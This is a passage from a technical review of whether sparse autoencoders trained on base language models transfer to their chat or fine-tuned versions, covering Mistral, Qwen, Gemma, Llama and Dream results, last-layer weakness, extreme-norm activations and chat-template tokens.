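In the base model, the chat SAE nearly matches the native SAE on loss (0.38 nats against 0.36), but it uses twice as many active latents and explains 4.5 points less of the variance.

### Sparsity and the asymmetry in Mistral

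The next table compares each transferred SAE with the native SAE in the same host. Squared error is the mean squared error that Kissane and colleagues report alongside the other measures.

| Transfer | Active latents | Squared error | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base SAE in Instruct model | 25% more | 26% larger | 0.02 nats higher |
| Mistral, Instruct SAE in base model | 24% fewer | 48% larger | 0.16 nats higher |
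| Qwen, base SAE in chat model | 33% fewer | 74% larger | 0.19 nats lower |
| Qwen, chat SAE in base model | 100% more | 18% larger | 0.02 nats higher |

All four transferred SAEs reconstruct the host's activations less accurately than the native SAE. The error grows less in the two transfers where the transferred SAE has more active latents (a higher L0) than the native one than in the two where it has fewer. With only four transfers this could be chance, but L0 differs enough to complicate every comparison. In Mistral, the base SAE has more active latents than the native SAE when used in the Instruct model, while the Instruct SAE has fewer when used in the base model.

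The two generations of Qwen SAEs give a rough idea of how much this matters. When the researchers raised L0 from 27 to 63 in the chat model, variance explained rose by 4.7 points and the loss increase fell by 0.15 nats. In the base model, raising it from 22 to 56 added 4.9 points and cut the loss increase by about 0.09 nats. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of L0, having 24% fewer active latents would lower variance explained by about 1.5 points and raise the loss by 0.03 to 0.05 nats. In the base Mistral model, the Instruct SAE explains 15.5 points less variance than the native SAE and increases the loss by 0.16 nats more.

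This estimate uses numbers from another model and from text with different formatting. It also assumes that an SAE that becomes sparser after transfer behaves like one trained to be sparse. Even so, the shortfall looks too large for the difference in L0 alone to explain.

The researchers don't explain the asymmetry. Mistral's fine-tuning may have made the model stop using some directions that the base model needs for ordinary documents, so that the Instruct SAE never learned them. Qwen shows no such effect on loss, though, since its chat SAE does almost as well in the base model as the native SAE. The study also has only one SAE per model, so an unlucky training run could have produced part of the difference. In their later post, the researchers say that a more rigorous analysis would train SAEs with several sparsity penalties and random seeds. Doing this for both versions of Mistral would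 show whether the asymmetry persists at equal L0.

### A mathematics fine-tune of Mistral 7B

Two months later, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea, 2024), a project for an AI safety course, tested MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The fine-tuning had updated every layer. If the layers below the SAE had stayed frozen, the activations would have been identical to the base model's and the SAE would have transferred trivially.

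The experiment used an existing SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 8 of the base model, and ran it in both models on 256,000 tokens of the Pile. As in the earlier study, the measurements of loss and variance explained excluded activations above a norm threshold (0.7% of positions).

| Host | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss increase | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 83 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 68% |
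| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 90 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 58% |

The loss increase hardly changes, but variance explained drops by 10 points. Kissane and colleagues' base SAE shows a similar pattern when moved from the base model to the Instruct model. Its loss increase goes from 0.12 to 0.10 nats, and its variance explained falls from 68.1% to 60.9%. In both cases, moving a base SAE into a fine-tuned Mistral harms reconstruction more than the prediction of ordinary text, even though the SAEs differ in width and layer and the host models were fine-tuned differently.

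However, nobody trained an SAE on MetaMath-Mistral for comparison, so the 0.01-nat difference doesn't show how much of the added loss comes from transfer. Such an SAE might have raised the loss by only 0.10 nats, or by the same 0.16 nats as the transferred one.

Kutsyk and colleagues also compared the two models' activations without an SAE. They gave both models the same text and calculated the cosine similarity of their activation vectors at each token, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.9648. A commenter on the post called this "almost identical" for vectors with so many dimensions.

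For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.9648 means that the squared distance between them is about 7% of either one's squared length. That distance can be a larger share of the variance, because variance is measured from the mean. A cosine of 0.96 is therefore compatible with a 10-point drop in variance explained.

Cosine similarity takes far less compute than training a second SAE, and Kutsyk et al. suggest using it to predict whether an SAE will transfer. Their evidence comes from two models. In one of them, a fine-tuned Gemma 1 2B with a cosine similarity of 0.67, the SAE failed to transfer.

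They then compared individual latents, which the loss doesn't measure. They sampled 1,000 latents, excluding inactive ones and those active on a large share of tokens, and calculated the correlation between each latent's values in the two models on the same text. The average correlation was 0.958, so most of these latents responded to the same tokens, with similar strength, before and after the fine-tuning. This is better evidence that latents keep their meaning than any of the loss figures, although the researchers did not inspect what the latents represented.

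A second comparison is less informative. For each latent, the researchers calculated which next tokens its direction would make more likely if converted directly into token probabilities, and they found an average similarity of 0.9996 between the two models. They acknowledged in a later edit to the post that a high score mainly shows that the matrix converting the residual stream into token probabilities had barely changed. The same SAE is used in both models, so its directions are identical and the comparison doesn't test whether the fine-tuned model still uses them.

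The choice of layer may have made the test easier. Activations at layer 8 have passed through only a quarter of the network, so fewer modified layers could have changed them. Engels's *Mistral-7B-Residual-Stream-SAEs*, the collection that the SAE came from, also includes SAEs for layers 16 and 24, so anyone could repeat the measurement deeper in the model without training anything. The choice of text also favoured the base SAE. The text came from the Pile, which the SAE was trained on, while people mostly use MetaMath-Mistral to solve mathematics problems. Kutsyk and colleagues list both the single layer and the choice of text among their limitations.

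### What the researchers concluded

Kissane and colleagues took their results as evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models "are often very similar". They also thought researchers could probably use base SAEs to interpret and steer chat models without training new SAEs. The Mistral results support the similarity claim reasonably well at the layers tested, especially together with the cosine of 0.96 in the MetaMath model. The Qwen results support it less clearly, because the base SAE leaves 41% of the chat model's variance unexplained, compared with 24% for the native SAE.

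*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) lists the study among the evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different models represent information in similar ways. A base model and its chat version are a very weak test of universality, since the chat version starts as an exact copy of the base model. Successful transfer between them shows that fine-tuning left much of the original representation in place, but it gives little reason to expect transfer between models trained separately.

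The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only the middle of the residual stream and had excluded extreme-norm activations from the main results. They had trained even the chat models' SAEs on the Pile, and suspected that chat-formatted text might have been better. A smaller test on instructions and replies gave worse reconstructions for both Mistral SAEs, though the base SAE stayed close to the chat model's own SAE on loss.

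They also called zero ablation a very unrealistic baseline for the residual stream. They thought a fuller evaluation would convert the higher loss into compute, by estimating how much less training would have produced a model with the same loss as the spliced one. On that scale, a loss increase of 0.10 nats could look far more serious than 98.85% recovered suggests, because small reductions in a language model's loss take a lot of extra training.

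Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues followed up the question of training text in their later post on Qwen. They trained SAEs on both the base and the chat model, using either the Pile or LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested how well each SAE could reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The base model's SAE trained on conversations did better than the chat model's SAE trained on the Pile, so for this purpose the training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. They wrote that they now thought it much less likely that one SAE could serve for every task.

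## Later tests across model families and layers, and the weak last layer

The first base-to-chat tests spliced SAEs into the middle of the network, and the MetaMath test used a layer a quarter of the way up. Other researchers have since moved base SAEs into the chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and into a diffusion model, Dream-7B. Measured by loss, most of these transfers worked about as well as the one into Mistral's Instruct model. The exception is the last layer, where base SAEs did clearly worse in both models in which researchers tested the effect on loss.

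### Gemma 2 9B: close on loss, further apart on reconstruction

Lieberum and colleagues compared base and native SAEs in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. They used 1,024 rollouts, with prompts from the fine-tuning data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. On these rollouts, the base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the native ones. The researchers published curves instead of a table, so they gave no exact figure for the gap. They had SAEs of several sparsity levels for each model, which allows a comparison at similar L0 that the Mistral and Qwen 1.5 tests did not.

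This result is stronger than the Mistral result on web documents, because the loss increase on rollouts sampled at temperature 1 estimates the KL divergence. So at these three layers, the base SAEs preserved the chat model's average predictions nearly as well as its own SAEs did.

The native SAEs were trained on documents in chat formatting, not on the chat model's answers. Lieberum and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the SAEs on chat interactions for anyone who needs a lower error. Native SAEs trained that way might have outperformed the base SAEs by more.

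The gap between base and native SAEs was wider on FVU than on loss. The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones, with little effect on the next token. This fits both results, but so does a simpler explanation. The base SAE's extra error may lie in directions that the later layers barely use, whether or not fine-tuning created them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require looking at what the error contains.

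Even if the missing features have little effect on average, they could matter a lot at a few tokens. Suppose the base SAE misses features that the model uses to decide whether to refuse, and this raises the loss on the first token of a 500-token answer by 5 nats. The average loss over the answer rises by only 0.01 nats, but the model might now answer a question it would have refused.

Lieberum and colleagues ran three further checks:

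- On the users' prompts, splicing in a base SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss, as the native SAE had done in Mistral.
- Base SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the smaller Gemma 2 2B chat model well on user prompts. The researchers had no native SAE for that model to compare them with.
- Rescaling the 9B chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's didn't help. Each SAE used fewer latents, but the trade-off between L0 and error became very slightly worse.

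The drop in L0 suggests that the chat model's vectors were somewhat longer than the base model's, but this mismatch seems to have done little harm.

### Gemma 2 2B: a small difference on top of a large loss

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The only available SAEs came from the base model, so they first checked whether these would transfer. On 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, splicing in a base SAE raised the loss by 0.8631 nats in the base model and by 0.8860 in the chat model, and they concluded that the SAE transfers.

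The two figures differ by only 0.023 nats, but both are very large. A loss increase of 0.86 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 58%, compared with about 10% for the base SAE in Mistral's Instruct model. The increase also fits poorly with the 98.6% loss recovered that Gupte and colleagues measured in the same base model. If 0.86 nats were the missing 1.4%, the gap between the ablated and the clean loss would be about 60 nats, but a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens has a loss of only 12.5 nats.

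Farrell and colleagues don't state which layer the figures come from or whether they spliced at the start-of-sequence token. The Gemma Scope SAEs never saw that token in training, so splicing there could explain much of the damage. If it does, both figures mostly measure a fault shared by the two host models rather than how well the SAE handles ordinary tokens in the chat model. There was also no SAE trained on the chat model for comparison.

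The unlearning experiment gives better evidence of transfer. Farrell and colleagues used a base SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and picked those that were active on biology texts but rarely active on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents became active in the chat model, they set it to a negative value. The model then answered fewer questions about hazardous biology correctly.

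As a control, the researchers kept the same triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This removed much less of the knowledge and raised the loss more, so the base SAE's directions had a specific effect in the chat model. When they repeated the control in the older Gemma 1 2B chat model, using an SAE they had trained on that model, the random directions worked just as well as the latents' own. Training an SAE on the same model evidently doesn't guarantee that a latent's direction matters.

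### Llama 3.1 8B: every layer, with one exception

He et al. tested the Llama Scope SAEs at every layer, which none of the earlier studies had done. They ran 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then spliced in 64 residual-stream SAEs from the base model, one with about 32,000 latents and one with about 128,000 at each of the 32 layers.

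At layers 0 to 30, the researchers found that neither the loss increase nor L0 rose significantly. L0 could change because they had converted their TopK SAEs to use a fixed threshold after training. At layer 31, the last layer, SAEs of both widths did worse. The researchers noted that this exception near the output might be interesting but didn't investigate it.

At layer 15, He and colleagues found that the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 nats in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model, at the same L0. They warn that the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the SAE suits the chat model better. They think predicting the chat text is more robust to the SAE's errors. The warning is justified because the two measurements used different models and probably different text.

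Without native chat SAEs, the test can't show how much of the 0.090 nats comes from transfer. ChatGPT wrote the answers in WildChat, so Llama was predicting another model's words. The loss increase therefore doesn't estimate the KL divergence, unlike the increase on Gemma's rollouts.

All 32 layers were tested in the same host model, on the same conversations and with SAEs trained by the same recipe, but only the last layer was weak. If fine-tuning had made the base SAEs gradually less suitable with depth, layers 28 to 30 should already have shown some decline.

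### Dream-7B: a native SAE at the last layer

Wang and colleagues supplied the native baseline that the Llama test lacked, though in a diffusion model. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model, using identical settings. They covered layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 (the final layer) and tested a range of L0 values at each.

The researchers spliced the base and native SAEs into the instruction-tuned model and measured the loss on masked tokens in ordinary documents. The two kinds of SAE raised the loss by nearly the same amount from layer 1 to layer 23, but by different amounts at layer 27. The researchers then repeated the test on 30-token answers that the instruction-tuned model had generated. The base SAEs still transferred well at the shallow and middle layers, but at layer 27 the base SAE raised the loss much more than the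 native one.

The early-layer results need some caution because splicing an SAE into Dream at those layers can lower the loss. Two SAEs that both improve the model's predictions may have equal scores without preserving the same computation. Each SAE was also trained on only 150 million tokens, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. If both SAEs were still missing many features, they could differ less in the middle layers than they would after full training.

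Wang and colleagues also spliced the same two SAEs into the base model, completing the four combinations of SAE and model. In the base model, the two SAEs increased loss by very similar amounts across layers and sparsity levels. The variance they explained differed more clearly at layer 1, but without a matching difference in loss.

At the last layer, the instruction-tuned model's SAE seems to work in the base model, while the base SAE does badly in the instruction-tuned model. This would be expected if fine-tuning added directions at that depth and kept most of the old ones. The asymmetry was reversed in Mistral, where the Instruct SAE was the one that transferred poorly, but that test was at the middle of the network.

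### Qwen3-1.7B: half the variance, and a latent that still works

To study why small models invent answers, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and examined its activations at the last token of each prompt. Kazei decomposed these activations with a Qwen-Scope SAE trained on the base model, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. The SAE explained only 50% of the variance at the layer it is meant for, the output of the last of the model's 28 layers.

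The 50% score is low, but things other than transfer could have caused it. The last layer may be hard to reconstruct in the base model too. The last token of a chat prompt is also an unusual place to test, because it is normally part of the formatting that opens the model's answer, which a base model's training documents rarely contain. Running the same SAE in the base model, first on ordinary documents and then on the same prompts, would separate these causes. Until then, the 50% is a reason for caution about using this SAE at this position, but not an estimate of how much transfer lowers the score.

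Some individual latents were still useful. One latent was active on every question the model refused and on 49% of those it answered wrongly. Its direction raises the probability of the word "As", which begins most of this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). Kazei added the direction to the last-layer activation on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. At a strength of about half the activation's length, the most likely next token became a typical refusal opening in all 30 cases.

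This comes close to the test proposed earlier, of steering a chat model's refusals with a latent from a base model's SAE. The result is weaker than it looks because, after the last layer, the model only normalises the vector and converts it into token probabilities, so any direction that points towards "As" will make "As" more likely. Only about a third of the answers that began this way became refusals, and Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening words. Another latent in the same SAE, linked to apologies, was active on 97% of refusals, but steering with it never made the model open with an apology.

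The "As" latent fits Lieberum and colleagues' idea of re-weighted features. A base model also has to predict "As" at the start of sentences, but nothing in particular would lead it to link the word with refusing. Fine-tuning seems to have given an existing direction a new use. If so, the direction transferred intact, but a label based on the base model's documents would miss its role in the chat model.

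### Reading activations from the wrong place

It is also easiest to feed the SAE the wrong vectors at the last layer. Kazei's stored activations contain 29 entries for 28 layers. The first is the embedding, and the last, "layer 28", is the residual stream after the model's final normalisation step. The Qwen-Scope SAE takes the stream from before that step, so Kazei had to read the SAE's input separately.

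The vectors before and after normalisation differ greatly in length. Before normalisation, the activations in Kazei's experiment had an average length of about 1,640. Normalisation divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a length of about 45 in a model with 2,048 dimensions. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. Ignoring those factors, the normalised vector would be about 36 times too short for the SAE. If the SAE had fixed thresholds, most of its latents would stay off. A TopK SAE would still pick its 50 latents, so its L0 would look normal despite the mistake.

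Directions don't carry over exactly either. Kazei fitted two linear classifiers to tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers, one on normalised activations and one on unnormalised activations. They were equally accurate, but pushing the model along the direction from the unnormalised activations had only half the effect of pushing it along the other direction.

Errors in layer numbering are harder to notice. Lieberum and colleagues count from zero and place their SAEs after each layer, whereas Kissane and colleagues describe their Mistral site as the stream entering layer 16. If both count from zero, the stream entering layer 16 is the stream leaving layer 15. Each layer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so an SAE placed one layer too high or too low may still give a believable score. The safest check is to splice the SAE into its own source model first and confirm that it reproduces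 the published figures. If it doesn't, the set-up is wrong, and a poor score in the chat model wouldn't show that the SAE transfers badly.

### Why the last layer might be different

| Chat model | Layers with a base SAE tested | Native SAE at the last layer | Result at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Lieberum and colleagues) | 9, 20 and 31 of 42, against native SAEs | no | no comparison |
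| Llama-3.1-8B (He and colleagues) | all 32 | no | worse than at all other layers |
| Dream-7B (Wang and colleagues) | six of 28 | yes | base SAE worse than native, most of all on generated answers |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Kazei) | the last of 28 | no | 50% of variance explained |

Llama and Dream differ in how they generate text, how they were trained and how their SAEs were designed, so the shared weakness is probably not specific to one experiment. But only the Dream result isolates the effect of transfer. The Llama SAEs might have failed at layer 31 because the chat model's activations there are hard for any SAE to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this difficulty in another diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, whose deeper layers needed more active latents to reach the same variance explained, even with native SAEs.

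One likely contributor is that no later layers remain to absorb the error. After the last layer, the model computes its output scores directly:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(x)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into one score per token. In the middle of the network, later layers may be unaffected by part of an error or may partly correct it. At the last layer, any error in a direction that $W_U$ uses changes the predictions directly. This can make a given error more harmful, but it applies to native SAEs too, so it can't by itself explain why the base SAE did worse than the native one in Dream.

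That requires the base SAE's errors to be larger or to lie in more harmful directions. Wang and colleagues think the base model's last layer lacks directions that the instruction-tuned model needs to follow instructions. The last layer is closest to the output, and fine-tuning changes which tokens a model produces. This would explain why the gap was wider on the instruction-tuned model's own answers than on documents, where its predictions should differ less from the base model's.

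However, the missing directions may not be new concepts. Kazei's base SAE already had a latent for the typical refusal opening, yet it left half the variance unexplained. Chat models also predict their own text with unusual confidence, as Mistral's Instruct model did on its greedy answers. Last-layer activations on such text may combine familiar directions in proportions that the base SAE rarely saw in training. If that is the main problem, training the SAE further on chat answers should fix it without adding many latents.

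The length of the activation vectors could also matter. The final normalisation removes any overall scaling, since $\text{norm}(cx) = \text{norm}(x)$ for any positive $c$, so fine-tuning could make the last layer's activations longer or shorter without affecting the predictions. Earlier layers have less of this freedom, because lengthening the residual stream there reduces the relative contribution of later layers. The Llama SAEs would be sensitive to a change in length because their threshold is fixed. A TopK SAE would be much less sensitive, because without its bias terms, doubling the length of the input would double the length of the reconstruction. This explanation therefore suits Llama better than Dream. Repeating Lieberum and colleagues' rescaling at Llama's layer 31 would test it without any training.

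Changes that accumulate gradually across layers seem less likely to be the main cause. The residual stream at the last layer should differ most from the base model's because it contains the changes fine-tuning made in every layer below, but most of those changes are already present at layer 30 of Llama, where the SAEs still worked. The Dream results are inconclusive because Wang and colleagues tested no layers between 23 and 27, and the decline could have started anywhere in that range.

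The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs would allow a better test because they cover every layer of both the base and chat versions of Gemma 3. Splicing the base and chat SAEs into the chat models at each of the last ten or so layers would show whether the decline is sudden and whether it also occurs with the chat SAEs. It would also measure how much the chat SAEs' extra training on chat answers helps at each layer. If that benefit is small until the last layer and then jumps, anyone reusing a base SAE could avoid most of the problem by working one layer earlier.

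## Special tokens and activations of extreme norm

The tests on Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and MetaMath-Mistral left out extreme-norm activations, the few vectors that are far longer than the rest. Reconstructing even these few vectors badly can worsen the host model's predictions throughout the text.

### Why a few activations are so long

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) summarises earlier research on where these vectors come from. Early MLP layers write very large values into a few dimensions at certain tokens, and the values are mostly the same whatever the text. Attention heads in later layers then give those tokens much of their attention, so researchers call them attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the head can put the weight on a sink without adding much to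 the residual stream.

In affected layers, most of the extra length lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, over 90% from layer 3 to layer 7, and 45% at layer 10. In that model, the extreme vectors dominate the middle layers, where most base-to-chat tests took place.

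To see how much the later layers depend on PC1, Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with its average over all tokens. The loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.01. When they used a separate average for each position in the text, Llama's loss didn't rise. Llama apparently needs a large value at the first position but gets no information about the text from it.

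A bad reconstruction at an attention sink can affect later positions, because later tokens attend to the sink in all the remaining layers. If the SAE changes the vector there, attention may shift to other tokens, or the heads may add a large, meaningless vector to the residual stream at each later position.

### Where they occur in base and chat models

Kissane and colleagues counted these activations in 100,000 tokens of the Pile. They rescaled the activations so that their average length was the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 64 for Mistral, 32 for Qwen and about 45 for Gemma. They then set a threshold for each model family.

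| Model | Threshold | Share of positions above it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 0.187% | 63% start-of-sequence, 26% first newlines, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 200 | 0.219% | 53% start-of-sequence, 46% newlines |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.049% | all start-of-sequence |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 50 | 0.169% | 29% start-of-sequence, 71% others in the first ten positions |
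| Gemma 1 2B | 300 | 0.189% | all start-of-sequence |
| Gemma 1 2B chat | 300 | 0.189% | all start-of-sequence |

Extreme-norm start-of-sequence tokens take up almost the same share of positions in each base model and its chat version, so the differences between the two come from other tokens. Newlines with extreme norms make up about 0.10% of positions in Mistral Instruct, twice the share in the base model. In Qwen's chat model, most extreme vectors occur at tokens where the base model has none. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which tokens act as sinks, so an SAE trained on the base model may receive extreme vectors at tokens that had ordinary activations in its training data.

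The share also depends on the length of the test texts. A start-of-sequence token is 1 of 2,048 positions in a text of 2,048 tokens, but 1 of 128 if the experimenter cuts the texts into pieces of 128 tokens.

### What the filter hides

Kissane and colleagues repeated their tests on the two chat models without the filter.

| Host and SAE | Extreme-norm activations | L0 | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Squared error |
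|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct, base SAE | excluded | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% | 1,327 |
| | included | 170 | 0.14 | 98.38% | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Mistral Instruct, native SAE | excluded | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% | 1,054 |
| | included | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.4% | 1,054 |
| Qwen chat, base SAE | excluded | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% | 344 |
| | included | 46 | 0.70 | 93.08% | −160.2% | 67,934 |
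| Qwen chat, native SAE | excluded | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% | 198 |
| | included | 28 | 0.43 | 95.73% | 76.2% | 198 |

The native SAEs do just as well with these activations as without them. The damage therefore comes from the transfer, not from the vectors being too hard for an SAE to reconstruct.

Removing the filter lowers loss recovered in Mistral by only half a point, but it increases the extra loss from using the base SAE instead of the native one from about 0.014 nats to about 0.055. In Qwen, the base SAE raises the loss less than the native SAE does when the filter is applied, but much more when it is removed.

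Most of the loss added by including Qwen's extreme-norm activations must fall on other tokens. Including these activations raises the average loss by about 0.46 nats, although they make up only 0.169% of positions. If all the added loss were at those positions, it would average about 270 nats at each, but a uniform guess over Qwen's vocabulary gives a loss of only 12 nats.

The L0 figures suggest that the base SAEs fail by activating thousands of latents at extreme-norm tokens. For the average to rise from 126 to 170 in Mistral, about 20,000 latents must be active at each of these tokens. In Qwen the number is about 16,600, half of all the latents. These SAEs use a ReLU, which limits neither the number of active latents nor their values, so a very long vector in a slightly unfamiliar direction can activate thousands of them. The vector needn't differ much from the base model's in relative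 terms. For example, if a vector is 25 times as long as the average (a hypothetical figure), a 5% change in it is longer than an average activation.

Kissane and colleagues don't say how they averaged variance explained over tokens, though the Mistral figures suggest an average of per-token ratios. The drop from 60.9% to 32.2% shows that reconstruction was very poor at a few tokens, but the size of the drop depends mostly on the averaging method.

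The filtered loss recovered may also be slightly too high. Mistral's ablated loss is 10.37 both with and without the filter, the same as its loss when the stream is zero at every position. So zero ablation apparently removed the extreme-norm activations even in the filtered test, while the splice must have left them in place to avoid the spreading damage.

Delisle and Tan produced a similar failure without changing the host. They trained SAEs on activations whose norm was at most ten times the median, then spliced them in at every position of the same model. The loss was higher than with SAEs trained on all activations, by 1.21 nats in GPT-2, 0.73 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B. On ordinary tokens, the GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs trained on the filtered activations reconstructed activations at least as well as the standard ones.

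The Gemma result helps explain the 0.86-nat increase in loss that Farrell and colleagues measured in the base version of Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE, which was not trained on start-of-sequence tokens. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, a standard SAE raises Gemma's loss by about 0.09 nats, so training without extreme-norm activations would bring the total increase to roughly 0.8 nats. The layers and texts may differ, but the similarity supports the suspicion that Farrell and colleagues spliced at the start-of-sequence token.

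### Total and content FVU

Extreme-norm activations can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. If an SAE reconstructs them well, they add a great deal of variance and very little error. Delisle and Tan therefore calculate a second score, content FVU, after removing PC1 from both the activations and the errors. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

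When the error along PC1 is close to zero, content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times total FVU, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles for each model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounted for 99.89% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1.

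When PC1 dominates the variance, total variance explained can hide almost all of the damage from transfer. Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance and both SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, but the native SAE misses 25% of the remaining content variance and the transferred SAE misses 40%. They would still explain 99.25% and 98.80% of the total variance, respectively. Delisle and Tan tested only native SAEs, but the same calculation works for a transferred SAE if PC1 is taken from the host's activations.

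Delisle and Tan also applied both scores to released SAEs, again on Wikipedia text. For the Gemma and Llama suites, they excluded start, end and padding tokens. Qwen-Scope's developers had removed extreme-norm activations from their training data without publishing the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. All three gave the same result at layer 18.

| Released SAE | Positions included | Total FVU | Content FVU |
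|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, L0 of 82 | all but special tokens | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, L0 of 110 | all but special tokens | 14.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, L0 of 60 | all but special tokens | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16, L0 of 35 | all but special tokens | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B base, layer 18, L0 of 50 | all | 22.5% | 2,077% |
| Qwen3-8B base, layer 18, L0 of 50 | all but extreme-norm activations | 32.9% | 33.7% |

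The Gemma 3 SAE has about half the total FVU of the Gemma 2 2B SAE, but their FVUs are almost equal outside PC1. Excluding special tokens was therefore enough to make the two scores agree in Llama but not in Gemma 3.

In Qwen3-8B, including the extreme-norm activations improves the total score, even though the error outside PC1 is then 20 times the variance outside PC1. In the base-to-chat tests, including them made the score look worse, so the unfiltered score isn't always stricter than the filtered one.

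Text length matters for the same reason. For a released SAE on Pythia-160M, total FVU was 2.4% on texts of 128 tokens and 11.9% on texts of 2,049 tokens, while content FVU barely changed, from 19.4% to 17.8%. A transferred SAE tested on short texts could easily seem to beat a native SAE whose published score came from long texts.

Comparing individual latents requires similar care. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much switching each one off raised the loss. Of the top 50, 47 had no close match in another run. Many combinations of latents can add up to PC1, and each run found a different one. So if the most important latents of a base SAE have no match in a chat SAE, fine-tuning may not be the reason. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents partly aligned with PC1, 77.5% of the top 50 had a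 match.

### Chat-template tokens

A chat template is the fixed formatting that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Activations at some template tokens have extreme norms, but excluding every template token could remove the positions that shape a chat model's behaviour.

Lieberum and colleagues excluded the tokens that open the user's turn from the training data for their native Gemma 2 9B SAEs, because these tokens' activations have much larger norms and are identical in every document. Excluding them loses little information. They come before the user's message, and a token can only attend to earlier ones, so their activations contain nothing about the request. The SAEs did train on the tokens that open the model's turn, which come after the message.

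Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-specific latents activate on template tokens. They trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of latents for two models and gives each latent a separate direction in each. They called a latent chat-only if its direction had almost no length in the base model. Of these latents, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on those tokens.

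The researchers then tested whether these positions affect the chat model's answers. On 512 conversations, they ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's activations, restoring the chat model's own activations only at template tokens. The KL divergence from the normal chat model was 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens. This reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they were testing, which had halved it on those early tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens, though a noticeable part of the difference remained.

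The evidence comes from one small model and one layer, but it raises a problem for tests on chat text. Kissane and colleagues tested SAEs on Mistral's answers by splicing them in only at the answer tokens. The template tokens before the answer kept their original activations, so later layers could still get from them anything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The small loss increase in that test therefore doesn't show that the base SAE captures what Mistral computes at the tokens between the request and the answer. Kazei tested one such position, the last token of a chat prompt, but had no native SAE for comparison.

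### Choosing how to treat these positions

| Treatment | What the loss includes | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Splice everywhere, but skip these positions in the averages | damage that spreads from them to other tokens | the SAE can replace the layer's output throughout a text |
| Pass the original activations through at these positions | errors made at the other positions only | the SAE works on ordinary tokens |
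| Run the test both ways and report each group of tokens | both, separately | either claim, plus an estimate of how much damage these positions cause |

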